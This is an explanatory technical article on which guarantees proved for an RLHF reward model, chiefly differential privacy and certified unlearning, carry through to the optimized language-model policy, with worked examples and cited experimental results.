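# Which formal guarantees on a reward model carry through to the trained policy

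## How a reward model shapes a policy, and what a certificate on it says

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers collect comparisons between pairs of answers, fit a reward model (a program that gives any answer a score) to those comparisons, and then train the language model to produce answers that score well. Researchers can sometimes prove things about the reward model, such as that it reveals little about the people who supplied the comparisons, or that its scores are never wrong by more than a stated amount. But users interact with the trained language model, and a guarantee proved for the reward model doesn't automatically hold for the language model.

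### From comparisons to scores

Training starts with a model that has learned to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a huge body of text. Supervised fine-tuning continues that training on prompts paired with good written answers. The result is a policy, which gives a probability distribution π(y|x) over responses y for each prompt x. The fine-tuned model usually also serves as the reference policy, π_ref, and later training keeps the policy close to it.

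Good answers take a lot of work to write, and qualities like tact or tone rarely have one correct example to imitate. Comparing two answers is often much easier, as Liu, Shi and Sun point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One response suggests apologizing, explaining the delay and naming a new deadline. The other tells the student to say they were busy and leave the professor to deal with it. An annotator prefers the polite response, which adds a record (x, y_w, y_l) to the dataset, containing the prompt, the winning response and the losing one.

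To turn such records into scores, developers mostly rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It assumes that every response has a true reward r(x,y), which nobody observes, and that one response's chance of beating another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(y_w beats y_l) = σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

With a difference of 0, the annotator is equally likely to pick either response. With a difference of 1, the annotator picks the better response 73% of the time, and with a difference of 3, 95% of the time.

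The reward model r̂ is typically a language model whose final layer outputs one number instead of next-token probabilities. Training minimizes the average of −log σ(r̂(x,y_w) − r̂(x,y_l)) over all records. The loss on a record is 0.31 if the winner scores 1 higher than the loser, and 1.31 if it scores 1 lower.

That loss depends only on differences between scores. Adding 5 to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change the fit, which is why Liu and colleagues stress that comparisons can identify only reward differences. A claim like "the scores are accurate to within 0.1" therefore means nothing until someone fixes a zero point.

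### The ideal optimized policy

The next stage trains the policy to score well without wandering too far from the reference. For each prompt, it looks for the policy π that maximizes

J(π) = E_π[r̂(x,y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref).

The first term is the average score of the policy's responses. The second uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average under π of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), which is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they diverge. The KL coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from π_ref. Developers include this penalty because r̂ is only a stand-in for r, and optimizing hard against it can lead to overoptimization, where the learned reward keeps rising while the true reward stalls or falls. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, tie this risk to the amount of preference data.

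This problem has an exact solution, and the proof takes a few lines. Define

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r̂(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x)·exp(r̂(x,y)/β) over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r̂(x,y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

Now put this in place of r̂ in J. The π_ref terms cancel, and what remains is

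J(π) = β log Z(x) − β·KL(π‖π*).

The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π = π*. So π*, the ideal optimized policy, is the unique maximizer. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) contains the same argument, while *EXACT* (2026) derives the formula with a Lagrange multiplier instead.

A constructed example shows what β does. Suppose a prompt has just two possible responses, A and B, the reference policy gives each with probability 0.5, and the reward model scores A at 1 and B at 0. With β = 1, Z = 0.5·e + 0.5 = 1.859, and A's probability is 0.5·e/1.859 = 0.731. Other values of β give very different policies from the same scores:

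| β | Factor by which A's odds grow, e^(1/β) | Probability of A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.105 | 0.525 | 0.475 |
| 1 | 2.718 | 0.731 | 0.269 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 |

The 0.731 is also the Bradley-Terry probability for a reward gap of 1, so at β = 1 the policy gives A about as often as the reward model predicts annotators would choose it. Lowering β to 0.1 makes the policy give A almost always, although the same reward model predicts that B would win 27% of comparisons.

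Adding a constant to every score multiplies the numerator and Z(x) by the same factor, so it leaves the policy unchanged, just as it leaves the Bradley-Terry loss unchanged. A response with zero probability under the reference policy keeps zero probability however high its score. As β goes to 0, the policy concentrates on the top-scoring responses among those the reference policy can produce, a limit described in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026).

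### What developers run in practice

Nobody computes π* for a real language model, because the sum Z(x) runs over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the size Zeng and colleagues give for Llama 3, there are more than 10^51 responses of ten tokens. Developers instead use algorithms such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) and group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which sample some responses to a prompt, score them, and adjust the model's weights to make the ones that scored better than expected more likely. These algorithms also limit how much each update can gain from a large change. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that such methods optimize surrogate objectives that approximate J.

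The identity from the proof also shows that any such policy's J falls short of the optimum by exactly β·KL(π‖π*), as *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) spells out. In the earlier example with two responses and β = 0.1, suppose training stops at a policy that gives A with probability 0.99 instead of 0.99995. The best possible J is 0.9307, and this policy loses 0.0044 of it, about half a percent. Yet it gives B 220 times as often as the ideal policy does. A proof about the ideal policy that depends on the probabilities of individual responses can therefore fail for a trained policy that is nearly perfect as measured by J.

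Instead of training a policy, best-of-N samples N responses from the reference policy and returns the one that the reward model scores highest. In the two-response example, it returns B only if all N draws are B, so it returns A with probability 1 − 0.5^N. This is 0.75 for N = 2, 0.94 for N = 4, and 0.99994 for N = 14, which is roughly the probability that optimization gave at β = 0.1. Only the ranking matters, so a reward gap of 0.001 gives the same best-of-N policy as a gap of 1. With a gap of 0.001, the ideal optimized policy at β = 0.1 would return A with probability 0.5025.

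Best-of-N also limits how far the new policy can move from the reference. The probability that a particular response y appears among N draws is at most N·π_ref(y|x), so the new policy gives that response at most N times as often as the reference does. The density ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) therefore never exceeds N, and the KL divergence from the reference is at most log N. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) derives bounds on this divergence and studies how errors in the reward estimate affect it.

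Some pipelines have no separate reward model to certify. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the formula for π* to rewrite the Bradley-Terry loss in terms of the policy's probabilities, and trains the policy on the comparisons in a single stage.

### What a certificate contains

A certificate is a proved statement about an artifact, together with its assumptions and a numerical bound. The statement must specify a property, a quantifier (for every input, on average, or with some probability), and the range the quantifier covers, which may be a probability distribution over prompts or a neighbourhood around one input. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) uses the word "certification" more narrowly, only for checks by someone who can't see the training data.

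Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) give a typical example in *Lumos*, a programming language for writing such statements about language models: on prompts from a distribution meant to elicit harm, the probability of a safe response is at least 0.99. To certify this, a tester draws independent prompts from the distribution, counts the safe responses and computes a confidence interval. If all of 299 prompts get a safe response, the tester can state the 0.99 bound with 95% confidence. If one of the 299 responses is unsafe, the bound falls below 0.99. With this method, Chaudhary and colleagues found, at 95% confidence, that Qwen-3 (4B) had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information on prompts from an adversarial distribution.

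Other certificates don't rely on sampling. Classical verifiers for neural networks try to prove that every input in a set leads to an acceptable output. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) takes a single prompt and explores the tree of possible responses, most probable branches first. The total probability of the finished responses that pass a check is a lower bound on the chance of passing, and one minus the total probability of those that fail is an upper bound. Both bounds hold with certainty whenever the search stops. But they apply only to passing the check, so if the check is a poor test of harm, they may not bound the chance of a harmful response.

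Whether an error bound holds on average or on every response deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets, because a summary can report either as "error at most 0.1". An average error of at most 0.1 still allows an error of 100 on one response in a thousand, which a bound of 0.1 on every response would rule out.

### Data certificates and score certificates

The certificates that researchers attach to reward models fall into two groups, according to what the property is about.

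Data certificates describe how the artifact depends on the records used to train it. Differential privacy is the best-known example. A training procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets that differ in one record and any set E of possible outputs, the probability that the output lands in E on one dataset is at most e^ε times the probability on the other, plus δ. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, no single record can change the probability of any outcome by more than about 10%. Unlearning certificates are also data certificates. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) defines exact unlearning as producing a model with the same distribution as one retrained from scratch without the deleted records.

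Data certificates describe a training procedure, and nobody can verify them from the finished weights alone. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argued this for unlearning by showing that two different datasets can lead to the same weights, so the same model could count as trained with a record or without it. Data certificates also don't imply anything about quality, since a procedure that ignores its data and scores every response 0 is perfectly private.

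Score certificates concern the scores a reward model gives, regardless of how it came to give them. An error bound limits the distance between r̂ and r. A robustness certificate limits how much a score or a decision can change within a neighbourhood. For example, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compute how far the reward model's parameters must move before a response that scored above its group's average falls below it, or the reverse. Calibration means that when the model implies a 73% chance of one response beating another, that response wins about 73% of the time. Fairness constraints limit how scores may differ between groups of people. The exception is robustness to tampered training records, which limits how much a score can change when the training data changes, and so concerns both the scores and how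 the model came to give them.

Policy optimization takes r̂ as one of its inputs, so it affects the two groups of certificates differently. A data certificate carries through to the policy if the optimization never reads the protected records again, because it is then only post-processing of the reward model. This holds whatever the values of the scores or β. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (Cho and Sun, 2026) builds a pipeline on this idea, applying privacy protection only to the reward model.

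Whether a score certificate carries through to the policy is a question of arithmetic. Optimization divides the scores by β, exponentiates them and shifts probability toward the highest-scoring responses. The scores that matter most afterwards may belong to responses that were rare or absent in the data used to check the reward model. Liu and colleagues ask what a good fit to the comparisons guarantees once the reward model becomes the optimization target.

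### What "carries through" means

A certificate on the reward model carries through to the policy when the policy has the same property, with a bound that can be computed from only the reward model's bound and quantities the developer sets or can measure, such as β or N.

For data certificates, "the same property" applies to the policy unchanged, because differential privacy is defined for the output of any procedure, including one that ends in a policy. Score certificates must be restated, because a policy gives responses, not scores. The corresponding quantity for a policy is its shortfall, which Cho and Sun define as the difference in J between the best policy for the true reward r and the policy trained on r̂, with J computed using r in place of r̂. A bound on the scores' error carries through if it yields a bound on that difference.

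In the two-response example, suppose a robustness certificate guarantees that rewording the prompt changes the reward gap between A and B by at most 0.1, and the reference policy still gives each response with probability 0.5. At β = 1, the ideal optimized policy gave A with probability 0.731 before the rewording and gives it with probability between 0.711 and 0.750 afterwards. This counts as a guarantee that carries through, because both bounds follow from 0.1 and β. A finding that the trained policy held up well on a set of reworded prompts would not count, because it is new evidence about the policy and does not follow from the certificate. A bound that contains an unknown, such as the true reward of the responses the policy has come to favour, would not count either.

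A bound can also be valid but useless, such as "the probability of A changes by at most 1", which is true of every policy. The size of the computed bound therefore matters as much as its existence, particularly at small β, where optimization is strong. It also matters which policy the proof covers. The short proofs cover the ideal optimized policy or best-of-N. Extending them to the output of PPO requires some control over KL(π‖π*), and calculating that exactly requires Z(x), a sum over 10^51 or more responses.

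## Differential privacy: when the policy inherits it and when it does not

A reward model's differential privacy carries through to the policy as long as no step after reward training uses the protected records again. Ordinary RLHF pipelines violate this condition in several ways.

### What ε and δ promise

In symbols, (ε, δ)-differential privacy requires a training procedure M to satisfy, for any datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set E of outputs,

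P(M(D) ∈ E) ≤ e^ε·P(M(D′) ∈ E) + δ.

The probabilities come from randomness in training, mostly noise that the developer adds on purpose. The inequality limits an attacker who inspects the finished model and guesses whether a particular person's record was in the data. The share of present people the attacker correctly identifies can be at most e^ε times the share of absent people they wrongly flag, plus δ. At ε = 1 with a negligible δ, an attack that wrongly flags 1% of absent people can identify at most 2.7% of those present. At ε = 8, which several of the experiments below use, e^ε is 2,981 and the same attack could identify nearly everyone present. The guarantee at ε = 8 only limits attacks that wrongly flag almost no one. For example, an attack that wrongly flags 0.01% of absent people can identify at most 30% of those present.

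The parameter δ has to be well below 1/n, where n is the number of records, because a procedure that picks one record at random and publishes it in full satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n.

### The post-processing theorem

If M is (ε, δ)-differentially private and f is any computation that doesn't use the dataset, then running f on the output of M is also (ε, δ)-differentially private.

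For the proof, take a deterministic f and any set E of final outputs. Let S be the set of intermediate outputs that f maps into E. The final output lands in E exactly when M's output lands in S, so

P(f(M(D)) ∈ E) = P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε·P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ = e^ε·P(f(M(D′)) ∈ E) + δ.

If f is randomized, the inequality holds for each fixed outcome of its random choices. It also holds after averaging over those outcomes, because f has no access to the dataset and its random choices therefore have the same distribution for D and D′.

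Now let M be reward training, and let f be everything that comes afterwards: sampling responses to public prompts, scoring them, and updating the policy. The theorem then extends the reward model's ε and δ to the policy that PPO actually produces, to every answer that policy writes, and to any model later trained on those answers.

Strong optimization does not weaken the privacy guarantee here, even though a small β turns a tiny difference in scores into near certainty. Suppose private reward training with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0 ranks response A above response B in 60% of runs. Changing one record can move that figure only to between 56% and 64%. With a very small β, the policy almost always gives A in the runs where A ranks higher, and B in the others. But the share of runs that end with a policy favouring A is still between 56% and 64%, so the policy reveals no more about the record than the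 ranking did.

### Spending the whole budget on the reward model

The standard tool for private training is DP-SGD, a noisy version of stochastic gradient descent. At each step it computes a gradient for every record in a batch, clips any gradient longer than a limit C down to length C, averages all the gradients, and adds Gaussian noise in proportion to C. Clipping limits how far one record can move the model, and the noise hides a movement of that size. But if many gradients exceed the limit, the average after clipping generally points in a different direction from the average of the original gradients.

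Cho and Sun argue that policies are harder to train privately than reward models. PPO and DPO both use the gradient of log π(y|x), which equals the gradient of π(y|x) divided by π(y|x). That denominator can be arbitrarily close to zero, so no fixed limit on the gradient's size holds for every record, and clipping may often distort training.

For the reward model, they freeze a language model and train only a linear layer on top of it. The score is r̂(x,y) = ⟨φ(x,y), θ⟩, where θ holds the d trained weights and φ(x,y) is the frozen model's internal representation, rescaled to length at most L. On a record (x, y_w, y_l), the Bradley-Terry loss then has the gradient

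−(1 − σ(r̂(x,y_w) − r̂(x,y_l)))·(φ(x,y_w) − φ(x,y_l)).

The factor in front is at most 1 in absolute value, and the difference between two vectors of length at most L has length at most 2L. With C = 2L, clipping therefore never changes a gradient, and privacy degrades training only through the added noise.

Their pipeline trains this reward model with DP-SGD on the full preference dataset. It then computes the ideal optimized policy if there are few enough responses to sum over, and otherwise runs best-of-N. They prove in Proposition 6 that the whole pipeline is (ε, δ)-differentially private by directly applying the post-processing theorem.

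The quality of the policy does depend on β. Cho and Sun prove that, with high probability, the policy's shortfall is at most of order

(1/β)·(d/n + d/(n²ε²)),

leaving out logarithmic factors. The first term is the ordinary cost of learning from n comparisons, and the second is the cost of privacy. The proof assumes that the true reward is linear in the same features, that the comparisons vary in every direction of the feature space, and that no candidate policy has a density ratio above some fixed constant. For a fixed β, they also show that no private method can beat this rate once n exceeds roughly d/ε.

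In this formula, the privacy term is 1/(nε²) times the size of the ordinary one, or a thousandth with 1,000 comparisons and ε = 1. Privacy had a much larger effect in Cho and Sun's simulations than this ratio suggests. With 1,000 comparisons, seven features and β = 1, loosening the privacy requirement from ε = 1 to ε = 2 cut the average shortfall by about half, from about 0.043 to 0.020. The constants and logarithms that the formula omits evidently matter a great deal at this scale.

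The simulations also show the effect of the 1/β factor. At β = 2 and ε = 1, with 1,000 comparisons, the shortfall was 0.024 for the private reward model and 0.270 for DPO trained with DP-SGD, which produced a policy worse than the reference. At β = 0.5, the private reward model did worse than private DPO with 100 comparisons (0.323 against 0.176), because stronger optimization amplified the noise in its scores. With 1,000 comparisons, the private reward model did better (0.070 against 0.093).

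Cho and Sun then trained a reward layer on 32,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of conversations rated for helpfulness and harmlessness. The frozen model was Google's Gemma-2B-IT. They set δ = 10^-5 and tested on 8,000 further comparisons.

| Method | What the percentage counts | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private reward model | Preferred response gets the higher score | 58.93% | 59.44% | 59.69% |
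| Private DPO | Preferred response gets the higher probability | 51.86% | 51.92% | 51.99% |
| Private reward model, then private policy training | Preferred response gets the higher probability | 53.02% | 52.85% | 52.82% |

This comparison is indirect. The lower two rows use the total probability of each response, which tends to be smaller for longer responses whatever their quality. More importantly, the top row measures the reward model, and a reward model that picks the better response 59% of the time may not produce a good policy. Cho and Sun give one example of the policy's own output, in which a user asked for the phone number of a company's chief executive. Best-of-N returned an invented number at N = 2 and N = 4, and a refusal at N = 8, 16 and 32. So although the proof that the policy is private is solid, there is little evidence that the policy is a good language model.

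### When later training reads the data again

In Cho and Sun's experiment, best-of-N samples from a public model and never touches the preference data. Most pipelines are not so tidy.

PPO needs prompts, and the preference dataset is an obvious source. If PPO uses them, the policy trains directly on text that the certificate was supposed to protect. In *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024) tested for memorization at each stage of training Gemini Nano-1 (1.8 billion parameters). They counted an example as memorized if the model, given its beginning, reproduced the rest almost exactly and a control model that had never trained on it did not. The final policy was unlikely to memorize the reward model's training data, even though the researchers had planted invented file paths containing people's names and labelled them as preferred. It could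 memorize examples from the reinforcement learning stage, although the risk was low and depended largely on the training settings.

That is somewhat reassuring, but differential privacy rules out much subtler leaks than near-verbatim copying. An attacker may be able to tell that a record was in the training data without extracting any of it. Such attacks are called *membership inference*, and *Exposing Privacy Gaps* (2024) applies them to preference data.

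Fine-tuning the reference policy on the same records is a more serious breach, because π_ref is a factor in the formula for the ideal optimized policy. Cho and Sun show that if all scores lie between −B and B, the ratio of the optimized policy's probability to the reference policy's lies between e^(−2B/β) and e^(2B/β). Suppose the reference policy answers a certain prompt with a person's address half the time if it was fine-tuned on that person's record, and one time in a billion if it was not. With B = 1 and β = 1, the optimized policy still gives the address with probability at least 0.5·e^(−2), or about 7%, even if the reward model gives the address the lowest possible score. Without the record, the probability would be at most 7.4 in a billion. Making the reward model private cannot close this gap. In practice, Pappu and colleagues found that most examples their model memorized during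 fine-tuning remained memorized after reinforcement learning.

This breach may occur even in research on private RLHF. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (Wu, Thareja et al., 2025) adds noise to the preference labels before training the reward model, but gets its reference policy by ordinary fine-tuning on preferred responses from the same corpus. The fine-tuning and preference sets each contain 38,821 training examples. If they come from the same conversations, the reference policy has learned from the true labels, and the guarantee holds for the reward model but not for the final policy.

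Choosing a checkpoint or a value of β by its results on private records is also a computation on those records. Suppose two checkpoints predict 500 and 501 of 1,000 private comparisons correctly, and the developer keeps the better one. Flipping the label of a single comparison on which they disagree can reverse the choice with certainty. Differential privacy with a finite ε and a small δ does not allow this. Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung (2026), in *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy*, acknowledge that their privacy budget excludes the pilot runs they used to select hyperparameters, and note that this is usual in work on private fine-tuning. Selecting a checkpoint using only public data adds no privacy loss, because it is post-processing.

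Developers also collect new comparisons as the policy improves. New records from new people don't weaken the privacy guarantee on their own. But if developers retrain the reward model on the old and new data together, they use the old records a second time, which adds to the privacy loss for the people who supplied them.

### Adding up the budget

A step that reads the records again doesn't have to destroy the guarantee. If that step is also differentially private, the two losses add up. Suppose the first stage is ε₁-private and outputs a, and the second stage sees both a and the data, and is ε₂-private for every possible a. With δ = 0 and outputs that have definite probabilities,

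P(a, b | D) = P(a | D)·P(b | a, D) ≤ e^ε₁·P(a | D′)·e^ε₂·P(b | a, D′) = e^(ε₁+ε₂)·P(a, b | D′).

This is sequential composition, and the δs add in the same way. For many small steps, some accounting methods give a lower total than the plain sum.

If the stages use disjoint sets of records, then by parallel composition the overall ε is the largest of the stages' ε values. Changing one record directly affects only one stage. Earlier stages don't change, and later stages only post-process that stage's output.

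In *Privately Aligning Language Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Inan and colleagues (2023) apply DP-SGD to supervised fine-tuning, reward model training and PPO. They assume that each person contributes to only one of the three datasets, so by parallel composition the finished policy has the same ε and δ as each stage.

They also explain why making only PPO private isn't enough. Much of DP-SGD's privacy comes from sampling, since a given record is probably absent from any given batch. But a reward model trained without differential privacy depends on every preference record and influences every PPO gradient, so sampling PPO batches doesn't protect the preference data in this way.

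The following constructed pipeline has ε = 2 for fine-tuning, ε = 1 for reward training and ε = 3 for PPO whenever those stages are private:

| How the pipeline uses the private records | ε for the final policy |
|---|---|
| Reward training only, with a public reference policy and public prompts | 1 |
| All three stages, each on its own share of the records | 3 |
| Reward training on the same records in five successive rounds | 5 |
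| All three stages on the same records | 6 |
| Private reward training, but ordinary fine-tuning on the same records | No finite guarantee |

Splitting the records keeps ε low but leaves each stage with less data. Cho and Sun simulated this with 1,000 comparisons at ε = 2 and β = 1. The shortfall was about 0.055 when half the comparisons went to a private reward model and half to a private policy update, compared with 0.020 when all of them went to the reward model.

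Private policy training can work reasonably well when the privacy requirement is loose. Wu, Inan and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to complete film reviews positively, using a public sentiment classifier as the reward model. The average reward was −0.24 before training. After training, it was 0.71 at ε = 1, 3.20 at ε = 4 and 3.32 without privacy.

### Labels and whole records

Everything so far depends on what counts as "one record", which papers on private RLHF define differently. *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback* (Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan, 2023) protects only the label, i.e. which of two responses the annotator preferred. Chowdhury et al. reason that the prompts typically come from datasets that are already public, so only the annotator's preference is private.

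Cho and Sun consider users rather than paid annotators, and they protect the whole record. Their example is a prompt from a 35-year-old software engineer in the Bay Area who has early-onset Parkinson's disease and asks about switching medication. Hiding only this person's preferred answer would do little for their privacy.

Which kinds of data reuse are harmless depends on whether the guarantee covers labels or whole records. Under label privacy, D and D′ contain the same prompts and differ only in one label, so PPO can use those prompts freely and the post-processing theorem still applies. Under record privacy, the same rollouts violate the theorem's premise because the prompts are also private. Fine-tuning on the preferred responses or choosing a checkpoint by its accuracy on the private comparisons violates the premise under either definition, because both use the labels.

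### What label privacy costs

Randomized response protects labels by flipping each annotator's label with probability 1/(1 + e^ε) before the developer receives it. This is the local form of label privacy, because it protects annotators from the developer too. It also removes most worries about reuse, because developers can retrain on the noisy labels or select checkpoints with them as often as they like, provided that nobody keeps the originals.

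The price is steep. At ε = 1, 73.1% of labels arrive intact and 26.9% arrive flipped, so the average signal shrinks by a factor of 0.731 − 0.269 = 0.462. Detecting a signal 0.462 times as strong takes about 1/0.462² = 4.7 times as many comparisons. In general, as Wu, Thareja and colleagues show, n noisy labels are worth about

n·((e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1))²

clean ones, which comes to 21% of n at ε = 1. They tested their method on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, with 38,821 comparisons:

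| ε | Labels left unchanged | Effective share of the data | Equivalent number of clean comparisons | Measured win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.25% | 97 | 0.530 |
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 6.0% | 2,329 | 0.554 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 58% | 22,517 | 0.607 |

The reference policy had a win rate of 0.538 before any preference training, so at ε = 0.1 the private method did not improve on it. DPO without privacy reached 0.704. The gap between 0.607 and 0.704 cannot be attributed entirely to privacy, because DPO is a different algorithm and the paper reports no run of its own method with clean labels. If the reference policy did learn from the true labels, the private results may also look better than they should.

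Label privacy adds much less error if annotators trust the developer with their real answers and the developer adds noise during training. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that, for a linear reward model, randomized response adds an error of order (1/(e^ε − 1))·√(d/n) to the estimated weights. With a trusted developer, the added error is proportional to 1/(εn), which falls much faster as n grows. Chen and Tan (2024), in *On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons*, study a setting with finitely many prompts and responses, where the average loss from choosing a wrong response falls exponentially with n. They show that label privacy with a trusted developer leaves the exponential rate unchanged as n grows without limit. That result doesn't establish how much loss privacy adds at a particular dataset size, but it suggests that the heavy losses in the table come from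 randomizing each label separately and are not inherent to label privacy.

### Protecting a person who contributes many records

Most people who give feedback give it more than once. Neither label privacy nor record privacy protects a person's contributions as a whole at the stated ε. Applying the definition k times, and changing one record each time, gives a weaker guarantee for two datasets that differ in k records:

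P(M(D) ∈ E) ≤ e^(kε)·P(M(D′) ∈ E) + k·e^((k−1)ε)·δ.

This is group privacy, and it deteriorates quickly. With ε = 1 and δ = 10^-5, someone who contributed five records has a multiplier of 148 and an additive term of 0.003. Someone who contributed ten has a multiplier of 22,026 and an additive term of 0.81, which is no protection worth the name. (The same inequality limits the influence of k poisoned records, or of k records that someone later asks the developer to delete.)

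When each person contributes m labels, randomized response can compensate by using ε/m for each label. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) show in *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* that this works badly. With ε = 3 and 50 labels per person, each label stays unchanged with probability 0.515, barely better than a coin toss. Their error bound for this approach grows with the square root of m when m is large, so asking each person for more feedback weakens the guarantee on the reward model's accuracy.

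Their alternative averages the gradients from all of one person's comparisons, so that each person counts once. It then discards averages that lie far from the rest and adds noise in proportion to the spread of those that remain. Averages over more comparisons cluster more tightly, so the noise can be smaller than a fixed clipping limit would require, and the error bound falls as m grows.

They tested it on summarizing Reddit posts, with 1,800 people contributing 50 comparisons each. At ε = 3, all the private methods lost more often than they won against the fine-tuned model they started from. At ε = 8, the new method's win rate on Gemma-2-2B rose from 39% to 63%. So in this experiment, training that protected everything a person contributed improved the model only at an ε where the formal guarantee is weak.

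### When there is no reward model to privatize

For mathematics and other problems with checkable answers, developers often replace the reward model with a program that compares the policy's final answer with a reference answer. The program is public code and contains no personal data. The private data are the problems and their reference answers, and the policy reads a problem every time it attempts a solution. Post-processing does not protect this data, because the policy trains on it directly instead of on the output of a differentially private reward model, so the policy update itself must be differentially private.

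The same is true of DPO and similar methods, which train the policy directly on preference records. Pappu and colleagues found that policies trained with one such method, identity preference optimization, were more likely to reproduce their preference data than policies trained by RLHF with a separate reward model.

Zhao and colleagues work out how to make the GRPO update private. GRPO samples a group of G responses to each prompt and compares each response's reward with the group's average. They combine all the responses to a prompt into one gradient, clip it to length C and add noise. Removing a prompt then shifts the sum of the gradients by at most C, however many responses the policy samples. Clipping each response's gradient separately would protect the prompt poorly, because removing the prompt would remove G gradients and could shift the sum by G·C. The method works only if rewards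 are normalized within each prompt's group, because normalizing across the whole batch would let one prompt change the gradients of all the others.

They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, at ε = 8. The percentages below are accuracies on two mathematics benchmarks, MATH and GSM8K:

| Benchmark | Before training | After private training | Gain from private training | Gain from non-private training |
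|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 49.1% | 51.6% | 2.5 points | 3.0 points |
| GSM8K | 70.7% | 74.3% | 3.6 points | 4.0 points |

Private training therefore kept 85% of the gain on MATH and 90% on GSM8K. A control run with the same noise and clipping but no reward signal stayed within 0.4 points of the starting model, so the improvement came from the rewards. About half of the MATH gain disappeared when the researchers also accepted correct answers in the wrong format. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test where the model had more left to learn, private training gained 4.7 points, only 45% of the 10.5 gained without privacy.

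These guarantees apply to one problem at a time, so a person who contributed many problems is protected only by group privacy, under which ε grows in proportion to the number of problems. At ε = 8, even two problems give a multiplier of e^16, or about 8.9 million. A smaller ε may be practical, at least on MATH, where Zhao and colleagues found that increasing the noise to the level for ε = 1 lowered accuracy by about 0.6 points.

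## Unlearning: why deleting data from the reward model does not delete it from the policy

People who supply comparisons may later want them deleted. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (Cianfarani and Cohen, 2026) notes that privacy law in the EU and California gives people versions of a right to deletion. A developer can respond by removing the records' influence from the reward model. But the policy was already trained on the old reward model's scores, and changing the reward model does not change the policy until someone retrains it.

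### What counts as unlearning

Exact unlearning, as defined earlier, means matching the distribution of a model retrained from scratch without the deleted records. Certified unlearning allows a small discrepancy. For every set S of possible models, it requires

P(updated model ∈ S) ≤ e^ε·P(retrained model ∈ S) + δ,

and the same inequality with the two models swapped. Exact unlearning is the case where ε and δ are both zero. *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data* (2025) contrasts such guarantees with empirical methods, which may be easier to run but offer no formal assurance about the result.

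Group privacy gives a differentially private reward model a weak version of this guarantee without a deletion step. But with ε = 0.5 per record and δ = 0, a user's four records can still change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to 7.4.

Both definitions concern the influence of specific records, so a model can stop giving an answer without having unlearned anything. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) argues that researchers overuse the word "unlearning" for language models. It proposes reserving the word for matching a retrained model, and using other names for teaching a model to refuse, lowering the probability of certain outputs, overwriting facts or filtering responses. In one of its examples, a developer trains a model on another company's mathematical solutions without permission. If the developer then teaches the model to refuse those problems, the model will pass a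 test of only those problems but may keep the general mathematical skill it gained from them. Refusing can also be the wrong result, because if a deleted fact also appears in the remaining data, a retrained model would still have learned it.

Reinforcement learning can also be used to suppress knowledge. *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability* (2026) describes using GRPO to make a Qwen2.5 model "forget" chosen targets from RWKU, a benchmark of real-world knowledge. Different reward designs improved the forgetting score by similar amounts, but some models had collapsed into refusing and others had only stopped giving direct answers. RWKU has no retrained model to compare against, as Yoon and colleagues note, so its scores can't be used to distinguish either behavior from unlearning.

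### The case that works

Let r̂_new be a reward model with an (ε, δ) unlearning certificate. The developer discards the old policy, goes back to a reference policy that never depended on the deleted records, and runs policy optimization again with r̂_new. Call that whole run f, including its prompts, its random seeds and its value of β. Had the records never existed, the developer would have applied the same f to a reward model trained without them. The post-processing argument therefore applies, with retraining in place of a neighbouring dataset. For any set E of policies,

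P(f(r̂_new) ∈ E) ≤ e^ε·P(f(r̂_retrained) ∈ E) + δ,

and the same inequality holds with the two models swapped. The policy inherits the reward model's ε and δ at any β, and PPO doesn't have to converge.

Removing the deleted records' influence from the policy requires a full policy training run for every deletion or batch of deletions. The run must start from the reference policy, the last checkpoint free of those records, because the old reward model influenced every PPO update.

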